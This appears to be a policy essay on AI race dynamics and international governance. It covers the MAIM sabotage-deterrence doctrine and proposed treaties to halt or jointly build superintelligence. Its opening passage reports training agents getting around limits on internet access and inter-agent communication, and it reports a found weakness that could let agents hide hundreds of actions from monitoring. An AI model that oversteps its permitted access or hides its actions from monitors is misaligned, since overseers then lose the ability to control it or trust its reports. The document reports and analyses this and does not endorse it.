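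Companies can therefore slow down during intense competition, even without an agreement. This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that a competitor can never risk stopping, but competition may still make companies less careful than they would otherwise be. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had already happened, covered only part of its work, and ended when the company decided it was ready. Outsiders could not fully check that decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier in the year by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not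 verified this.

It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the original failure. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments involved, so the agents got around existing limits. A company under less pressure might have built stronger limits, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without competitors. The public record also over-represents acts of restraint, since companies announce their pauses but have little reason to announce the tests they skipped.

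These cases are an even less certain guide to how states would behave. A company that breaks into another firm's systems may face lawsuits, regulators and worried customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. No court or regulator has similar power over the United States or China. A company that falls behind loses money, but a government that falls behind may think it would lose its independence. A government might also keep a similar incident secret for military reasons. But some kinds of restraint are easier for governments, because they can pass laws that bind all their companies and can negotiate with each other. The 2026 record shows that a frightening incident can lead a competitor to slow down, but not whether a state would do so before an incident, or for long enough to matter.

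### If the rival is less careful

The strongest reply to the case against racing is also Anthropic's reason for changing its policy. If a careful state holds back and a reckless one continues, the world faces most of the same dangers, and the reckless state decides how to handle them. The careful state also loses its influence over safety standards.

Suppose a rival racing alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and will otherwise dominate. If a second state joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%, and each state has a 35% chance of winning. If the second state values catastrophe at 0 and victory at 1, it should join if it values living under its rival's dominance at less than about 0.78. Many governments would probably value it at less than that, so they would race even though doing so made catastrophe more likely.

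Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. Their final payoffs favour racing in that case, but part of their doubt is that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. Their main answer is that no government can be certain. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and a state that holds back can still influence its rival through threats, agreements and inspections. In 2025 they doubted that a race to AGI had begun, and in 2026 Rendall and colleagues doubted that China was racing.

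Katzke and Futerman likewise argue for restraint by both sides, with each able to check the other. This answers the objection that they want one state to disarm alone, but their conclusion then depends on an agreement that does not yet exist. A government could accept every step of their argument and still race while it negotiated, in case the talks failed. That would make the talks harder, because the other side would find it easier to see the racing than the good intentions behind it.

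Rendall and colleagues suggest that, even without an agreement, a state could give its rivals any method it finds for keeping AI under control, since no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging, but those devices did not require the Soviet Union to build fewer weapons or build them more slowly. A reckless rival would readily adopt a safety method that required no sacrifice, but might ignore one that delayed its work by months.

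## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears a reckless rival can race it, wait for an agreement, or threaten to sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national policy built around this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

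Their strategy has three parts. Deterrence, through MAIM, would stop great powers from bidding for dominance. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, mainly by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. Competitiveness would keep a country strong in the meantime, for example by making AI chips at home in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

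Hendrycks and colleagues rejected three other policies. They thought lifting all restrictions would arm terrorists. They thought a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because nobody could check who was complying. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, they argued, would be visible to satellites and might provoke an attack, as Katzke and Futerman had also warned.

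### From detection to response

MAIM starts from a point Shulman and Armstrong made in 2011, that a state close to superintelligence exposes every other state to an accident or domination. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would wait passively for either.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a state that started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it.

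A rival would first look for signs of a recursion by spying. It could then choose from a ladder of responses:

1. espionage against the developer
2. covert sabotage that slows or spoils the project
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical strikes on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

The ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

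### Why it might already be in force

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that most AI laboratories have poor security and that powerful states could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years. They also point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

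In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposers made the weaker claim that MAIM would become the default as nations became aware of the possibility. The difference matters because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a government that has not noticed its project is vulnerable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. Abecassis asked why there had been no visible threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. Sabotage could have been kept secret, but a threat has to reach its target to deter it.

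Even if MAIM is the default, its proposers want states to maintain it deliberately. They compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. States would similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They would tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyber capabilities so that they had less need of missiles. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran consumer services. AI systems might eventually inspect the sites and, to protect secrets, report only whether each one was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give states time and a reason to develop verification, and do not want it to last for decades.

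Two parts of their strategy conflict, because strong security stops terrorists from stealing a model but also keeps out the foreign spies MAIM depends on. Some level of security might stop a terrorist group without stopping a great power. But Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to keep out Chinese spies as well, and a government that followed his advice would weaken MAIM.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

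Mutual Assured AI Malfunction takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, but it works quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's cities and armed forces | A rival's AI project |
| When a state carries it out | After a nuclear attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
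| What triggers it | Missile launches, which sensors can detect | Research that may look like ordinary AI development |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
| Whether the target can recover | Hardly at all | Often, by rebuilding |
| Whether the attacker must repeat it | Probably not | Probably, each time the project recovers |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. The conditions include a clear and visible trigger, knowing who attacked, being able to strike back after an attack, and a shared understanding of the rules. They also note that a nuclear weapon cannot launch itself, whereas an advanced AI might escape its makers' control.

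Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these conditions apply only to retaliation. MAIM is a form of pre-emption, in which a state acts because it sees a threat coming, so its ability to sabotage doesn't need to survive a first strike. The target also doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of failure can deter it anyway. This deals with the objections about attribution and retaliation, but the trigger for sabotage is still hard to see. An unsigned comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether sabotage would work make it less stable than nuclear deterrence.

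Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. A government in a crisis could therefore wait. Under MAIM, a strike that would work early may fail later, because a state that completes superintelligence might be able to prevent any attack. This gives the leading state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to attack soon.

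### When a threat is believable

Suppose state A has a project that state B may want to stop. B's threat is credible if carrying it out would leave B better off than doing nothing:

chance that sabotage works × loss it averts > expected cost of retaliation

Suppose B counts losing its independence as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a 60% chance that A's project will end in A's dominance or something equally bad. Stopping the project for good would then avert an expected loss of 60. If sabotage has a 70% chance of working, it averts an expected loss of 42. If it also has a 10% chance of starting a war that B counts as a loss of 300, the expected loss from war is 30. That is less than 42, so the threat is credible. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to see how changes in the technology affect the threat.

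| Situation (illustrative numbers) | Chance sabotage works | Loss averted | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few large, visible data centres | 70% | 60 | 42 | 30 | Yes |
| Hidden or dispersed computing | 40% | 60 | 24 | 30 | No |
| Fast progress, and B waits for proof | 35% | 60 | 21 | 30 | No |
| Fast progress, and B acts on suspicion | 70% | 30 | 21 | 30 | No |
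| A can rebuild, so sabotage only delays it | 70% | 15 | 10.5 | 30 | No |

If A hides its computing or spreads it over many sites, B may miss enough of it for the project to survive. In the table, this lowers the attack's chance of success from 70% to 40%, below the 50% needed to justify it.

When progress is fast, B may notice a recursion too late if it waits for proof. If it has a 50% chance of noticing in time, its overall chance of success halves to 35%. If B acts earlier, it is less sure that the project is dangerous. It might then put the chance of disaster at only 30%, and so expect to avert a loss of only 30.

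But fast progress can also frighten B into acting. If B were certain that A's success meant ruin, successful sabotage would avert a loss of 100. Even a 35% chance of averting it would then be worth 35, more than the expected loss of 30 from attempting sabotage. The threat therefore depends heavily on B's beliefs, which A has to guess.

Wildeford and Delaney focus on the retaliation that sabotage could provoke. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, as they might, their threat of sabotage would not be believable. But China might doubt that America would start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre.

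In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that sabotage would work. As Mazarr later summarised their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Those who proposed the strategy assume there are far fewer important targets, because the most advanced projects need vast amounts of hardware in one place. Who is right depends on how concentrated the computing for a recursion would be, which could change as the technology does.

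The condition also suggests that small, secret acts of sabotage are much more likely than missile strikes. If covert interference has only a 2% chance of starting the same war, its expected loss is 6, and even a delay worth 10.5 would justify it. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises where people play governments in an AI race, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development in an exercise, though he acknowledges that the sample was small.

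### Why a believable threat might still fail

Even if B is willing to carry out its threat, A may not be willing to stop. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A threatened state might as well continue its project, since the sabotage might fail.

Suppose A values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if sabotage ruined its project. With a 70% chance of sabotage working, A has a 30% chance of gaining 100, worth 30, against a 70% chance of losing 20, worth −14. It expects to gain 16 by going ahead. To deter A, B would need either a better than 83% chance of success or a way to raise A's loss above about 43. (These numbers, too, are illustrative, and they leave out A's own fear of losing control of its AI, which would make the project less attractive.)

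Abecassis describes these two methods as deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the state even if the plan succeeds. Analysts often consider denial more stable. Since sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

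Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Threats against a recursion might also push the rival towards less dangerous methods. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable case for slowing a race down, but by then the other states would be choosing between letting the rival continue and punishing it, which is the choice Abecassis warned about.

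### Recognising a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state watching its rivals might miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. A state that is quicker to respond is less likely to make the first mistake but more likely to make the second.

A recursion may not have an obvious beginning. AI already helps with AI research, and Abecassis expects that help to increase smoothly, so a developer could take many small steps without clearly crossing a line. Even developers find it hard to predict a model's abilities, which can improve considerably after the main training ends. A foreign government would have to judge all this from the outside.

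A state might also have very little time to act. Abecassis worries that a recursion could be over before rivals had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. But rivals would have to agree to inspections first. The proposers hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He suggests that the state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as unrelated industry, though this would amount to blackmail.

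Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. Governments could begin with a vague warning and clarify it through talks or, if talks failed, through small acts of sabotage. The comparison has limits, because the operators of a power grid know when it has gone down, while a small act of covert sabotage may look like an ordinary technical failure. This makes retaliation less likely, but the target may not realise it has been warned.

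Mazarr and his co-authors feared that intense mutual surveillance would end in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since frightened states might attack each other even without the doctrine. But the doctrine could add to the fear, because a developer that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work, and hidden work alarms rivals more.

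Abecassis would move the red line back to the production of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, and states would have more time to respond. Deterrence would then apply to advanced AI in general rather than only to the final step, which would delay some of AI's benefits. Because the earlier line would cover so much commercial work, governments would probably find it much harder to accept than a line around full automation.

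### Would states really attack?

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and launches a pre-emptive attack in response to an imminent danger. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, but the earlier a state acts against a project, the closer its attack comes to prevention.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from getting AGI. In MAIM, the state that is behind attacks the leader, but this finding suggests that the leader is more likely to attack its rivals before they catch up. This may be because a state that has AGI has seen what it can do, whereas a state without it would have to risk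 war based on a forecast of what a rival's AGI could do.

Their low estimate has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China later got the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither case involved a technology that leaders thought might disarm them completely.

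In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, read the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's work as a warning that the race would make war more likely if leaders believed in powerful AI. People who explain the technology to governments may therefore be adding to the danger. Clark noted that most people would still want policymakers to know about it, but he didn't think this settled the matter. Tomasik had faced the same worry in 2013.

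By September 2026, American analysts were openly discussing attacks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered how the United States should respond if China was about to reach AGI first. He preferred sabotage by cyberattack or physical infiltration, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and listed missile and bomb attacks on data centres as the last and most dangerous option. Iran had already hit Amazon data centres with missiles during its conflict with the United States that year. Those strikes showed that data centres are vulnerable, but they are little evidence of what would happen if both sides had nuclear weapons.

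The Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the idea a "dangerous delusion", compared attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism, and warned that such proposals might become official policy. The editorial is not a statement of Chinese strategy, but if officials in Beijing read American threats the same way, they will see aggression where Hendrycks and Khoja see self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, much as people came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

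### Making sabotage harder

Some of the critics at RAND have proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence about them, and each invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also hide, disperse and defend their data centres. Better cybersecurity, disaster planning and work on AI safety would protect the rest of society.

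His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one state power over the rest. He expects the first serious harms to come from terrorists, criminals or AI systems that act on their own, and sabotage between great powers would do little against any of them. His plan is much weaker if progress is sudden, because a hidden and well-defended project would be ideal for a bid for dominance, and a promise not to attack would protect it.

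Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. They present this as a way to avoid disaster however the transition to AGI goes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States could start without China's consent, which is an advantage over MAIM's more ambitious versions. But the Chinese government would have to decide whether the new defences around American data centres were meant to help them survive an attack or to make an American bid for dominance unstoppable.

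## Treaties to halt superintelligence or to build it jointly

Without an agreement, each government has to guess what its rival is building and why. A treaty would set out what each may build and give each a way to check that the other is complying. Some proposals would stop all work on superintelligence, while others would have states build it together or under common rules. Supporters of both often cite the United States' 1946 offer to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

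### The offer of 1946

In March 1946 the American government published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal led the committee's advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The advisers proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, while countries kept safer work such as medical research. They rejected a ban on bombs backed only by inspections. The same plants could supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge their owners' intentions, and countries would still have competed for uranium. Under the advisers' plan, cheating would be easier to recognise, because a country that enriched uranium on its own would be in breach whatever reason it gave. The authority would spread its plants across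 several countries, so if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plenty of warning and plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. The Baruch Plan added punishment for violators, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and settle the controls later. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

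Each plan required one side to take a large risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Stalin also expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted in the UN, as Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence*, so giving up the veto would have left it exposed. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations, which probably made its offer less convincing.

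Supporters of joint development can point out that in 1946 the United States offered to share control of the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had it. They can also use its advisers' main idea, that joint ownership of dangerous facilities may be easier to police than national ownership under inspection. People who want to stay ahead can reply that the United States would not disarm first and the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze that left it behind. Supporters of a halt can conclude that states should agree before anyone has the weapon. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to surrender it, but one country would still have to give up a lead.

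Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about AI, found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but the support may be weak or cynical. For example, a government can endorse international control because it expects its rival to refuse.

### The case for stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Because it is short, people with very different politics could support it. It leaves open who would decide that a scientific consensus existed and what would happen to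 a country that refused to stop.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, had already set out a longer plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for about 20 years, including bans on AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its developers' control. In the second phase, they would build international institutions strong enough to keep those limits in place despite rivalry between states. An international laboratory called GUARD would pool researchers and resources during this phase. Countries would develop very powerful AI only in the third phase, once scientists knew how to keep it under human control.

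The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed case for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on course to solve the alignment problem before they build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Many experts think this is too pessimistic, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

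Supporters of a halt want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver doesn't know where the edge is but knows it is getting closer. Waiting would also make a treaty harder to carry out, since more countries would have advanced chips, governments might build secret data centres, and AI might be able to do the forbidden research itself.

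The halt would also have to cover nearly the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think other developers would catch up within a couple of years.

### How the draft agreement would work

The draft has fifteen articles and builds on earlier proposals such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Developers could not avoid the rules by arguing that their systems fell short of this definition, because any unauthorised work beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

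The first set of limits applies to the number of operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Scher and colleagues call the figures best guesses that would need further study.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
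| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The upper limit would require new models to be trained with less compute than many existing ones. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about three times as much training compute as the limit allows. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much through further training. The drafters would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limited training compute, which inspectors can measure.

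The draft would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the 10²² threshold and two years to reach 10²⁴.

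Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to an approved data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. This would give countries a reason to join, because membership would be the main way to get advanced chips legally.

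The limits on compute would soon fail if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to use it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That training run would be too small to need approval, and sixteen H100s could complete it in about three days.

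The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide what to ban and what to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. The drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Scher calls checking compliance with such a ban one of the plan's weak points, because small research groups are easy to hide.

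The technical body would also inspect facilities, track chips and adjust the limits. An Executive Council would supervise it, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision, including one to carry out a surprise inspection on its own territory. Baruch had tried to deny the great powers this kind of veto, but Scher and colleagues accept it because no agreement could work without both countries. This arrangement makes the draft easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, but it gives other countries little influence and makes it hard for the council to act against either of them.

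A breach would normally lead first to diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If a country was still trying to build superintelligence, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions would have to be proportionate and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The rules would also apply to countries outside the agreement.

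MAIM relies on similar threats, but the draft would use them to enforce written limits that its members had already accepted. A country that didn't join would face the same threats without having agreed to those limits. The council might be unable to act against the United States or China, so enforcement against either would still depend on one nuclear power's willingness to attack another's data centres.

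The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments could prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Ending it would also require a cautious AI project under global monitoring. A successful halt could therefore lead to joint development, but the draft does not describe that project or who would control it.

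The drafters acknowledge that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement in 2025. They describe a gradual route, which could start with the United States and China jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly describes countries first building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, and perhaps using it later for a global moratorium. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents an earlier version of the agreement. It doesn't recommend stopping at such preparations, because the danger may not become any clearer before it is too late.

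### One project for the world

A joint project would let research continue while giving rivals less reason to race, because each would share in the result. Its closest precedent is the authority that Acheson's advisers proposed, which would have run the dangerous nuclear plants on behalf of every country.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended a similar body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), and a global cap on training compute. A companion proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively and share the benefits fairly. MAGIC would own the finished system, so whoever controlled the consortium's decisions would control the most powerful technology in the world.

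The voting rules would therefore matter a great deal. If each country had one vote, the United States and China would risk losing control to countries that had contributed little. If both had vetoes, either could stop the project or block the use of the project's system. If votes depended on contributions, the United States would probably dominate, since it has most of the compute.

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested learning from Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Members voted according to their share of the investment, which gave the United States a majority at first, and other countries gained influence as their shares grew. Intelsat shows that a technological leader may accept partners if it starts out in charge. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, so the precedent is more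 useful for a coalition of American allies than for a project meant to end a race with China.

The atomic comparison also has a weakness. A country that seized one of the authority's plants would still have needed time to make bombs, whereas a member that copied the weights of a finished AI model could use it as soon as it had enough chips. Bostrom's worry that members would take shared research home for secret projects is therefore even more serious once the system exists. A joint project would need strong security against its own members, and probably some control over their chips.

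### A convention at the last moment

It may be too early for countries to decide who should control superintelligence. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that they prepare now for a convention to govern the intelligence explosion, but hold it only when the explosion is about to begin. They would agree in advance on technical benchmarks, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had passed the threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call the convention. The plan also includes verified pauses by other countries.

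Besides addressing loss of control, delegates to the convention would need to work out how democracy could survive once machines did the work of soldiers and police. They would also have to consider new weapons, competition for resources in space, and what rights AI systems should have if they might be conscious. MacAskill leaves it to the convention to decide how countries would share power and who would own the finished systems.

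A late threshold would give governments much stronger evidence that the problem was real and let them use advanced AI to help them deliberate. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might also help countries monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. But if nobody can trust the AI, it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Supporters of an early halt also doubt that experts would recognise the threshold in time. If they are right, the convention might begin too late for countries to stop.

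The United States could offer a one-month pause without giving up much, since it would use up only about a sixth of a six-month lead. However, a month is very little time to write a treaty. Scher and colleagues note that START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Delegates could probably finish in a month only if most of the text were ready when the pause began. Otherwise they would have to extend the pause or settle for an agreement on how to continue the talks.

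Countries could instead begin with a framework convention, agreeing first on general aims and adding detailed rules later. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes one for sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions about it. Unlike MacAskill's plan, it could start before an intelligence explosion. Countries could join before agreeing on limits, but the convention would do little to slow a race until they added them.

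### Slower development under joint rules

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement slows development without handing it to one international project. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, racing leads to disaster.

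According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the basic idea is an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, so that each could take the time it needed to become confident that its systems were safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo adds that the countries should spread power widely and keep the process reversible. Unlike MAGIC, this approach would not produce a single finished system under one owner. But more people could then misuse the power they had, so the rules would have to keep working after the most powerful systems existed.

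Plan A would allow far more economic growth than a halt. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production. A payment called the Citizen's Dividend would let the average person's wealth grow by about the same factor. These figures come from the group's own economic model, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. If the model is right, governments would have to keep AI safe while managing faster change than any government has before.

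A reader who commented on the group's announcement questioned the scenario's politics, which seem to assume that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and of competition with China. The reader also wondered why a government that thought AI was this dangerous would leave it with private companies, and doubted that a deal with China could work under private ownership. Government ownership might make the deal easier to enforce, but it would also concentrate power that Plan A is supposed to spread.

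### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who may build | Who must join | What triggers action | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nobody | Not specified | No trigger; the ban would start now | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for about 20 years, and AI that improves AI | Developers within strict limits, and later an international laboratory | Individual countries first, then members of a treaty | No trigger; countries would start now | Scientists can keep very powerful AI under control |
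| MIRI draft agreement | Training above set limits, and research towards superintelligence | Nobody, though smaller models may continue | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Governments accept the danger and sign | Reliable alignment, protection against misuse and a monitored global project |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI outside the consortium | The consortium | Enough countries to enforce the cap worldwide | Members found the consortium | No set end |
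| Intelligence explosion convention | Frontier development in the United States for one month | The convention decides | The United States at first, then other participants | Benchmarks that an expert panel confirms | The pause lasts a month; any later rules depend on the convention |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Development beyond jointly agreed limits | Developers under joint regulation | The United States and China | Both governments act before superintelligence arrives | Superintelligence in 2040, under shared rules |

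Countries could adopt some of these proposals in sequence. They could start with the limits in Plan A, tighten them into a halt if safety research went badly, and later let a joint project do the most dangerous work. Reversing the order would be difficult, because a halt would be much harder to impose once many developers had powerful systems.

### What a halt would give up

The obvious objection to a halt is that people would lose the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues concede this, and add that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. But they argue that people would still have existing AI systems and new ones built for particular uses.

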